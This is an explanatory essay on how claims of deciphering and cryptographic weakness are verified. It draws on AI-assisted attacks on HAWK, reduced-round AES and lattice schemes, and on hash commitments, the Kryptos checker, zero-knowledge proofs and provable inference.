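Sometimes a historian can compare a reading with a document that the solver did not use. In August 2025 Ruth Selman of the UK's National Archives challenged the public to read a ciphered letter that William Perwich sent from the court of Louis XIV on 9 April 1670. In *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, Selman reports two solutions, one from Matthew Brown and the other from a team of three. Both treated the cipher as a transposition, which rearranges the letters of a message. The decoded letter included court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had also reported on the same day. Both solutions could have contained the same mistake, but a mistaken reading could hardly have produced the same gossip as the ambassador's report.

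A letter from Napoleon's time allows a similar check on an AI's work. On 16 March 1809, Napoleon told his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marshal Marmont a message in cipher giving the positions of the main French and allied armies. The only available image of the resulting letter was a low-resolution scan from a 1969 French army journal. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave the image and one instruction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which produced a reading in about six hours.

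Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) describes a letter of about 1,300 signs, with 155 different symbols. Astra found a historian's table that already gave the meanings of 33 symbols, covering about a third of the text, and worked out the rest. Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would give coherent and historically consistent text.

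A rough calculation supports him. If each of the 122 unknown symbols could have stood for any of 1,000 letters, syllables or words, identifying them all takes about 10 bits per symbol, or 1,220 bits in total. Shapiro notes that most European languages are about as redundant as English, so the remaining 870 or so signs contain at least 2,800 bits of redundancy. That is more than twice what is needed, so the reading as a whole passes easily, provided that Astra copied most of the signs correctly from the poor scan.

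The deciphered letter also agrees with the surviving correspondence between Eugène and Napoleon, which, according to Linternaute, lists the same armies in the same order, with similar troop numbers. The letter's opening mentions earlier letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month, which would place it in late March, shortly after Napoleon's order. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports that Church published the transcription, the table of symbols and a program that repeats the decryption. By Church's account, the solution was checked by Satoshi Tomokiyo, who runs the historical cipher site Cryptiana and was on the team that solved the Perwich letter. Tomokiyo then marked the cipher as solved and corrected its date from 1807 to 1809.

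The match with the correspondence is less independent than the one for Perwich's letter, because DeepTech reports that Astra itself compared the text with historical records. If Astra used those records to fill in uncertain symbols, the agreement on those symbols isn't evidence that it read them correctly. Individual details are also less certain than the letter as a whole, because a symbol that appears only once could stand for any name or number that fits the sentence, while one that appears 20 times has to make sense in all 20 places. A historian who wants to cite the size of a particular regiment should first check how often its symbols occur, and whether Astra worked out their meanings from the cipher or took them from Napoleon's letters.

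## How is a published claim of a cryptographic weakness confirmed?

A researcher who finds a weakness in a modern cryptographic scheme often has no result to show, such as a deciphered message, because the new attack, though faster than earlier ones, is still far too slow to run.

A published claim of a cryptographic weakness can fail in three ways. The mathematics may be wrong, in which case there is no attack. The estimate of how much computing the attack needs may be off by a factor of millions. Even if both are right, the attack may have no practical effect, because nobody uses the scheme or nobody will ever have enough computing power. Anthropic published three results in 2026 that differ in how far outsiders could check each of these points. Claude models did much of the research for all three.

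### HAWK: an attack that anyone can run

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which a user signs messages with a secret key and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and in May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the third round of a competition for new signature standards. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to recover HAWK's secret keys with far less work than previously thought necessary.

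HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are meant for use, and the designers supplied a weakened version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that they ran the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys and recovered a working secret key for each, in a few hours on one 96-core server. They also released the program.

Anyone with a similar server can test the claim. The tester generates a new pair of HAWK-256 keys with the official HAWK software and gives the attack program only the public key. The program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes (The Hacker News, 2026). If the official software accepts signatures made with the key that the program returns, the attack works against HAWK-256. Anthropic could not have prepared the answer in advance, because the tester generated the keys.

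The program returns a 592-byte key that will not match the tester's own but signs equally well, so a tester who only compared the two keys would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. The program does not recover the 96-byte secret from which the official software builds a key.

The public record of successful runs of this test comes from Anthropic. The Hacker News looked for an independent rerun on 29 July and did not find one. In October *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on the foundations of post-quantum cryptography, still cited only Straznickas and Weis for the recovered key. Others may have rerun the program without publishing, since rerunning someone else's program is hardly worth a paper.

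Outsiders checked the mathematics more thoroughly. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, replied on NIST's public forum within hours that the result had checked out independently, according to Ivezic's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). This was a quick check of the mathematics, not a rerun of the full demonstration. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest problem an attacker has to solve.

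The withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), but the designers had already had weeks to look for a mistake because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June. They knew the scheme better than anyone and had strong reason to defend it, so their agreement is the best evidence that the mathematics is right.

Other people separately reached similar conclusions. Hengyi Luo posted a weaker attack on HAWK that used a different mathematical approach, and said GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that, later the same week, a human researcher reached results similar to Claude's.

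### How much weaker is full-size HAWK?

Straznickas and Weis did not try to recover a HAWK-512 key because their program's running time grows too quickly with size. On a single processor core, the program took 19 seconds at size 64 and 8.6 minutes at size 128. At size 256, the expected running time is about 355 core-hours, roughly 2,500 times as long as at size 128. Each doubling multiplies the running time by a much larger factor than the one before, so only estimates exist for the sizes meant for use.

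The paper lowers the estimated number of gates, or elementary logical operations, needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. For HAWK-1024, the estimate falls from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². The HAWK-512 estimate allows for about four million repetitions of the attack's most demanding step, at 2⁸⁶ gates each. A reader can check that multiplication, but the gate count for each step comes from a model of a computation that nobody has performed at that size. The model also leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory, as did the designers' original estimate.

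The same paper gives a second estimate for HAWK-512 of about 2⁸¹ gates, based on assumptions that are common in the field but unproven. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 100 million, although both are for the same attack and nobody disputes the mathematics.

Even the figures for HAWK-256 depend on what one counts. Anthropic announced that the work required for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Ivezic points out that this pair does not appear in the paper's own table, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ under one convention and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² under another. At about three billion cycles a second, a modern core would complete 2³⁸ cycles in about a minute and a half, but the attack is expected to take 96 cores several hours, or about 2⁵² cycles in total. The 2³⁸ figure is useful for comparing attacks under the same convention, but not for estimating how long a computer would need.

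The attack put no one's data at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and nobody can yet recover its full-size keys. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken but was less secure than the team had hoped. Doubling its size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's appeal was its speed and short signatures. The team said a larger version could not compete, so they withdrew the scheme.

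### Claims that failed

A month earlier, on 25 June, four researchers had claimed a more dramatic attack on HAWK. According to their analysis, the attack would remain feasible even against much larger versions of the scheme. The analysis relied on four assumptions that they found very plausible but had not tested, so they did not call HAWK broken.

The Finnish cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen tested the attack's assumptions by building it with AI models. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that this took 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts. A key stage succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The size 16 result is weak evidence by itself, because 51 trials at the size 8 success rate would produce only about 0.35 successes on average. Stronger evidence came from a quantity that Saarinen linked to the number of attempts the attack needs.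 It grew about 360-fold when the size doubled, whereas the roughly cubic growth claimed in the original paper would mean an increase of about eightfold. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the original paper, later acknowledged on the NIST forum that one of the assumptions was invalid.

Checking the mathematics can also settle a claim without any experiment. In May another paper claimed to break ML-KEM, a NIST standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key, along with HAWK and two other schemes. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports a flaw that Apon found in the ML-KEM attack. The attack's central calculation gives the same result for any two secret keys that share a certain piece of public data, so it cannot reveal the secret.

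### Seven-round AES: a speed-up that nobody can run

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's data. Its most common version, AES-128, scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers also attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Nasr and Carlini report a faster attack on seven rounds in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, which Anthropic released on the same day as the HAWK paper. The previous attack, from 2013, takes as much work as 2⁹⁹ encryptions. Claude's attack takes 200 to 800 times less work, depending on how one counts it.

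The attack still takes at least 2^89 encryptions, so the researchers "have no hope of verifying it by actually running it end-to-end". They tested it in pieces instead.

They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. Trying every key takes only about 17 million attempts, while the attack needs about 69 billion units of storage, so it is a very poor way to break the miniature cipher. The run shows that the parts of the attack work together, but it cannot show that the attack is faster than trying every key when AES is full size.

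They also tested most of the attack on real seven-round AES. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an explanation of the work for programmers, reports that the test recovered all 50 keys the researchers had planted. This suggests that the tested parts work at least 94 percent of the time, since a lower rate would produce 50 straight successes less than once in 20 tries. But the researchers skipped two steps that are too large to carry out and supplied the correct results themselves, so the test could not show how often those steps would produce false matches. For that, Nasr and Carlini rely on a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and on exhaustive calculations for small cases, neither of which proves that the complete attack works.

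To estimate the speed-up, they wrote and timed programs for the two most important parts of both the new attack and the 2013 one. They then calculated the figure for the whole attack by multiplying those measurements by the number of times each part would have to run.

Confirming the attack took far longer than finding it. Claude had the main idea after three days and a finished method a few days later. According to Anthropic, two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident the method was right, partly because they were not cryptographers and had to learn the field first.

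The difference matters because a language model can write a convincing account of a nonexistent attack as easily as of a real one. A sceptic can check the HAWK claim by running the program without reading the account, but somebody has to read the argument for the AES claim, including the statement of any computer-checked proof. If models produce plausible claims faster than experts can read them, real weaknesses may go unnoticed among the false ones. Saarinen has proposed that anyone who publishes an AI-assisted attack should include either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target.

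Claude's result on seven-round AES has some outside support too. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, submitted the day after Anthropic's release, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also report savings in time and memory over the 2013 attack. Because another team improved the same attack, Claude's result is more believable, but the figure of 200 to 800 remains unconfirmed by their paper.

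The "800 times faster" figure may be correct, but it also gives a misleading impression of how much easier the attack has become. The attack requires someone to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of data under one unknown key. That is exactly as many as in the 2013 attack, and it exceeds the amount of computation, so speeding up the computation alone leaves the largest requirement unchanged. Ivezic points to a variant in the same paper that balances data and computation better. By that measure, the gain over 2013 is about 2.7 bits, or six- to sevenfold.

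The attack has no practical effect on anyone who uses AES. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* calculates that just sending the required data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. The real cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

### The lattice papers: a theorem about very large sizes

The third result concerned cryptography that people already use, so a practical attack on it would be an emergency. ML-KEM and its companion standard for signatures, ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it.

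On 30 November Anthropic published papers, with computer-checked proofs, that describe a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research. The standards use a kind of lattice with extra structure that makes it efficient. For this kind, the computation the algorithm needs grows much more slowly with size than experts had believed possible.

Reviewers had good reason to be wary of such a claim. In August, Daniel Simon had published a quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected with lattices. Saarinen tried to have its proof formalized and found at least two steps that looked wrong, and three other researchers then showed that the algorithm could not work. The computer-checked proofs made such a failure much less likely for Anthropic's papers, so reviewers could concentrate on what the result meant for the standards.

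Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of the recipients belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Over the next two weeks, they worked on improving the attack and calculating how much computation it would need against the standards. They published their findings on the same day as the papers, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

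The group found that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA as people use them, the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It called the scale "galactic". The attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards.

CIRG disclosed in a footnote that it had used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. An arithmetic mistake by the models would hardly matter, because even if the estimate of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ were a trillion times too high, the correct figure would still be about 2⁹⁶⁰. A bigger risk is that CIRG and its models missed an improvement, since the estimate covers only the best version they could find in two weeks. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether it will ever need less computation than existing attacks at the sizes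 in use.

### How can a correct theorem be harmless?

The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives little information about how many steps an attack takes at any particular size. Suppose, for example, that an old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps at size *n*, and a new one takes *n* to the power *c* × log₂ *n*, where *c* is a fixed number that the theorem doesn't specify.

At size 256, log₂ *n* is 8, so the new attack takes 2 to the power 64*c* steps. The theorem is true whether *c* is 1 or 20. If *c* is 1, the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps, far fewer than the old attack's 2¹²⁸, and the scheme is seriously weakened. If *c* is 20, the new attack takes 2¹²⁸⁰ steps and is useless at that size. It is still slower than the old attack at size 4,096 and becomes faster only somewhere before size 8,192.

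The attack also gains little from the way the real standards scale. The theorem gives the attack an advantage when each structured part of the lattice gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more parts.

The finding changed what researchers believe about these lattices but did not make anyone's messages readable. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called it a huge development in cryptanalysis but no imminent danger to current encryption, and added that constants like *c* "can be and very often are improved". Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and CIRG took this, along with other findings in the papers, as meaningful evidence that schemes built on those lattices are secure.

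CIRG recommended that organisations continue to switch to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also advised them to choose the highest security level each application can support. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, recommended no immediate action for systems that already use the standards, and warned that people who change keys in a hurry may make mistakes that expose their data.

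### What the headlines confused

Many readers first heard about the finding through rumours. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, recounts that on Saturday 28 November the Guardian reported that AI laboratories were holding cryptographic findings that might upend the security of the whole internet. Outsiders could not test these findings because nobody had published them. By Monday morning, the New York Post was warning that AI could soon break the security of much of the internet, in a story that a reader linked under Aaronson's post.

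A technically accurate sentence can still mislead. Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". This makes sense to a theorist, who judges security by how the computation needed for an attack grows with key size. But someone who has just installed ML-KEM could easily think it means a quantum computer would be able to read their messages.

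Coverage in July had made similar mistakes. Ivezic objected to reports that AI had broken post-quantum encryption, because HAWK is a signature scheme, not an encryption scheme, and no standard had adopted it. Other reports understated the result by saying that Claude had found only programming errors. The HAWK weakness is in the design, so every correct implementation has it and no software patch can remove it.

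Reassuring reports can also blur the difference between mathematics and practice. The summary above Otto's article says that the November research weakens the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". The change was large for theorists, but the amount of work needed to break ML-KEM at the sizes people use had barely changed, because the older attacks were still the most efficient ones known.

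## Can a result be confirmed while it stays secret?

Outsiders could examine the attacks on HAWK, AES and lattices because Anthropic published them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found other weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet, and were keeping the details secret. Cryptographers have several ways to confirm a claim about a secret without revealing the secret, though each confirms less than people tend to assume.

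### Publishing a fingerprint

A commitment is a value that someone publishes while keeping a secret, so that when they reveal the secret later, other people can check that it hasn't changed. Most commitments use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. With the popular function SHA-256, the hash always has 64 characters. A small change to the text produces a very different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer calculates a hash almost instantly, but the only known practical way to recover the text from a hash is to guess texts and hash them.

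An astronomer who thinks she has found a new moon could publish the hash of a sentence giving the moon's position, then spend a year checking her observations. When she reveals the sentence, anyone can hash it to confirm that the sentence existed when she published the hash, but this doesn't show that the moon exists.

A hash also hides a secret badly if people can guess it. Suppose a court clerk publishes the hash of either "guilty" or "not guilty" the day before a verdict. A reader can learn the verdict early by hashing both and seeing which one matches.

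Something similar happened to the title of Anthropic's lattice paper in November. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title on X so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the AI models Gemini and Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be".

Rumours had already revealed the subject, and titles in this field reuse the same phrases, so a guesser did not have to pick the title's 16 words at random, which would have been hopeless. If a guesser is unsure about eight places in a title and has 20 candidates for each, there are about 26 billion combinations. A good graphics card can hash billions of short texts a second. The guesser would know when to stop, because a wrong title would not match the hash.

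The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the string along with the text. With 128 random bits, even someone who had guessed the right title would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings to confirm it, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion a second. Hoskinson can't have added a secret string, because DeBono's guess matched the hash. Either way, the hash was evidence only that Hoskinson knew the title, and even a hash of the whole paper wouldn't have shown whether the paper was correct.

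### The Kryptos checker

Hashes can also let people test guesses at a hidden answer. Codebreakers have solved three of the four coded passages on Kryptos, a sculpture by Jim Sanborn that has stood at CIA headquarters since 1990. The fourth passage, K4, has 97 characters. In June 2026 the investment firm Paradigm, which had taken charge of the secret, opened an automatic checker for proposed solutions to K4.

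According to Paradigm's *Project Kryptos*, Sanborn typed the answer into a new computer, which hashed it and sent only the hash to a Google service that stores secret keys. The service combined the hash with a key to make a tag. Paradigm then wiped the computer. To test a proposed solution, the checker has to send the solution's hash to the service, which combines it with the same key, and compare the resulting tag with the original. Paradigm's staff can therefore run the checker without being able to read the answer.

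The key prevents the kind of guessing that exposed the lattice title. If Paradigm had published a plain hash, anyone could have tested billions of guesses at home. Instead, each guess must go through Paradigm's site, which charges $1 a guess to stop people from trying huge numbers of candidates. Schneier reported in *A New Clue for the Kryptos Sculpture* that Sanborn's own email service had charged $50 an attempt. Paradigm's *Kryptos CTF* offers no prize for K4, so a lucky guess would not earn the fees back.

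At 1.5 bits of information per letter, there are about 10⁴⁴ sensible texts of 97 letters, so nobody could try them all even if checking were free. The fee matters more for a solver who has already ruled out most of them. A program that produces a million plausible readings could test them all against a public hash in under a second. Here each test costs a dollar, so testing them all would cost a million dollars, while someone with one carefully worked-out solution would pay only one.

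The checker also gives no partial credit. It rejects an answer with 96 of the 97 letters right just as it rejects one with none right, because neither answer's hash resembles the correct one. Paradigm reports a surge of AI-assisted attempts on K4, none of them successful. It suggests that solvers have had no way to tell whether their tools are improving, and has published ten easier puzzles for practice, with a $1,000 prize for each.

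If the checker accepts an entry, the text matches what Sanborn typed, but the person who entered it may not have deciphered anything. Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* reports that two writers found the answer among papers in the Smithsonian's archives. To show they had broken the cipher, a solver would also have to publish a method that turns the coded letters into the answer.

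### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann has two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are identical. He takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Then he shows them to Ann and asks whether he swapped them. Ann can always tell because the colours differ. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

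Similar methods work for computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the output, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In March 2026 Google published a proof of this kind to support a claim about code-breaking. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated, though that is still far more than any existing machine has. The claim depended on a new quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer, which Google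 did not want to give to attackers.

Google therefore used the circuit as the hidden input to an ordinary program. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 randomly chosen inputs, checked every answer, and counted the operations and quantum bits (qubits) the circuit needed. Google published upper limits on those counts, along with a proof that the program had run without error.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1 percent of inputs would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024 random tests. A circuit that failed for one input in 1,000 would pass about once in 8,000 attempts. But the program tested only one building block, which the full attack uses repeatedly. Google's estimate that the whole attack would take minutes also assumes a certain kind of future hardware, and a proof about a circuit can't confirm that assumption.

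A more basic problem emerged two weeks later, when Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original checking software accepted. Google's two circuits each used over two million of the most resource-intensive kind of operation. The forged proof gave a count of zero, although the circuit behind it used almost six million. Keegan Ryan had found bugs in the program that did the counting. The zero-knowledge method had correctly shown that the program ran and gave that output, but the output was wrong.

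Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits stressed that they did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs change whom a reader has to trust. The reader no longer has to trust Google's physicists about the circuit, but does have to trust the people who wrote the program, the compiler and the proof system. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it.

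The secret lasted two months. Gidney (2026), who designed the hidden circuit, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the French researcher André Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers, combined their ideas and published circuits that needed similar resources. This confirmed Google's claim better than the proof had, because anyone could examine the published circuits.

Gidney had expected the secret to come out, and now favours open publication. When people hear that a secret solution exists, they are drawn to the problem because they know they won't be wasting their time. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten. Babbush and Neven had argued that publishing the details would help attackers, while publishing unsupported estimates could cause panic. The proof gave defenders a figure they could plan with, but it kept the method from attackers only briefly.

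### Proving which model gave an answer

People who use an AI model through the internet usually can't tell which model is answering. A company that passes questions on to several models might secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the reply. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2 November 2026) describes a remedy in which the provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response.

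Such a proof doesn't show whether the response is correct. If the model claims that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 93, the proof will confirm that the model gave this answer, but multiplying the two numbers will show that it is wrong. A correct pair of factors might also come without such a proof.

Provable inference could help more with showing where a result came from. For example, if Weis had kept proofs for Claude's replies, they could support Weis's statement that Claude adapted the software that factored RSA-896. But they would not show how many failed attempts Weis discarded. Also, an idea can be credited to a model only if nobody put that idea into its prompt.

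The method is also slow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that applied to all 44 minutes Claude took to read the Cyphral Distich, proving the run would take two to three days on the same hardware.

### What did Anthropic and OpenAI announce?

Rumours about AI and encryption circulated before either company confirmed anything. In late November, readers of Aaronson's blog asked about them, and he answered that he had heard of a discovery, without naming his sources. The lattice papers confirmed that there had been a discovery. On 30 November, Aaronson added that he had no specific information about imminent dangers to encryption in current use, "just a huge number of rumors that I can't entirely dismiss". He could not trace their origin.

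On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies named neither the companies nor the systems, and reporters could not tell whether the statement referred to the lattice papers. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

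The Financial Times linked the warning to Anthropic and OpenAI the next day, and the two companies confirmed it on 5 December. In a joint statement that both published (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were always there. The companies say the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers, leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

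The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

Many reports gave the credit to AI, as in the headline of ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies said more carefully that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". This could mean that a model did nearly all the work, as Claude did on seven-round AES, or that the researchers supplied important ideas themselves.

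### How much of this rests on trust?

Outsiders can't check whether the mathematics behind the withheld findings is right, how much computing an attack would need, or whether the attack would have any practical effect.

The best public evidence about the mathematics comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling the Financial Times that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse has no AI model to sell and could easily have said something vaguer, but his agency learned of the discovery from the NSA. He has not said publicly whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves or accepted the NSA's conclusion, so there may have been only one government check.

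The companies' decision to replace their own cryptography sooner is further evidence that the weakness is real, because they would be unlikely to take on that expense for one they had made up. This evidence isn't strong, since the NSA had asked for faster action and Google had already set a 2029 deadline because of quantum computers alone.

Both companies benefit if people think their unreleased models are powerful. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which gives it a reason to impress investors but also makes a false announcement legally risky. Overall, the companies very likely found real weaknesses, but there is much less evidence about how serious those weaknesses are.

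The two companies' findings would support each other only if both had found the same weakness without sharing information. The companies have not said that it was the same one, and outsiders cannot check that the teams worked separately because the companies are withholding the dates.

Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed which standards are affected, or whether the findings slightly weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them or defeat them completely. The NSA's guidance doesn't include these details either. In it, the agency tells operators to remove several encryption methods, but according to Matishak and Martin, it never describes those methods as broken or weakened, and they already lacked approval for the operators' networks.

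Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts had told reporters there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right, and this was good advice for anyone about to panic. But the lack of evidence is weak reassurance about these particular findings, since the evidence would be secret whether they were minor or severe.

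### How urgent is the threat?

The official descriptions of the threat differ. In the three-agency statement of 2 December, the NSA and its partners wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a notice it signed alone the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

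Both can be true, because a threat that is several years away or affects only a few systems is not "immediate and widespread". The companies instead ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which leaves open how worried a government should be.

The two government texts also have different readers. The NSA's notice was for people who protect military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose someone records a message in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2046, and an attack becomes practical in 2036. The attacker can then read the message ten years too early, and no upgrade made after 2026 can prevent that. The same attack would hardly matter to someone whose bank login changes every year, as long as the bank upgraded before 2036.

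In June a presidential order gave US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish by mid-2027. Because they know what the weaknesses are, their earlier date suggests how much more urgent the work has become, but it is only a rough guide because they have fewer old systems to replace than a government does.

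An unnamed US official put it more bluntly in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026): "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." The article describes the government's and the companies' statements of 5 December as coordinated, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the danger is small. Still, the companies had a reason not to understate the danger, because they would look very foolish if an attack followed within weeks.

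### Should the findings stay secret?

One argument for secrecy is that organisations replace cryptography slowly. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that some protections are built into equipment for its whole working life. Publishing a usable attack today would therefore give attackers years to use it. Even naming an affected scheme might help them by showing where to look. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other countries' laboratories could make the same discoveries.

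That last argument also shows the limits of secrecy, because if others can find the weaknesses, withholding the method only delays them. Gidney's experience suggests that the delay may be short, and every capable laboratory now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. However, Google's circuit was easier to rediscover than most secrets because the team had already published the main ideas in earlier papers. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named a scheme, so others have much more to search.

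In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues for outside confirmation. He says the government should brief cryptographers and allow them to speak, and that NIST, not the NSA, should represent the government in public. The choice of agency matters because the NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it can benefit from weaknesses that other people don't know about. Soghoian adds that panic is an expensive way to make a major upgrade. Cryptocurrency prices plunged during the week of the announcements, while traders tried to work out what the warnings meant.

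A panel like the one that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers could study the withheld findings in confidence and report only whether the mathematics is right and roughly how much computing an attack would take. The public would still have to trust the panel, but its members would not be selling AI models or collecting foreign intelligence. Most arguments for secrecy are about the method, so they don't count against publishing this verdict.

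Reviewers could also test the claim without learning the method. If the attack is practical to run on a small version of the affected scheme, they could generate new keys, as a tester can for HAWK, and ask the companies to recover them. Success would confirm that the attack works at that size. If the attack would take too much computation at any useful size, the companies could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a computer-checked proof of their theorem. This would hide the reasoning, but the reviewers would have to see the theorem, which would probably reveal which scheme is affected. This approach would therefore suit a confidential panel better than a public website.

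Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already stopped AI cryptography research at the laboratories and proposed rules for future work. In their joint statement, the companies had argued against slowing such research. If the halt continues, it will delay research that could show whether the weaknesses get worse.

The companies' joint statement contains no hashes of their technical reports, but they could still publish them. This would take almost no work, and adding a long random string to each report before hashing it would keep the hash from revealing anything about the weaknesses. Once the affected systems are out of use, anyone could check that the reports the companies release are the ones they had in 2026.

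## What does it show that a proof has been checked by computer?

Like Anthropic's lattice papers, many of the long proofs AI systems produced in 2026 came with a computer check, usually in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

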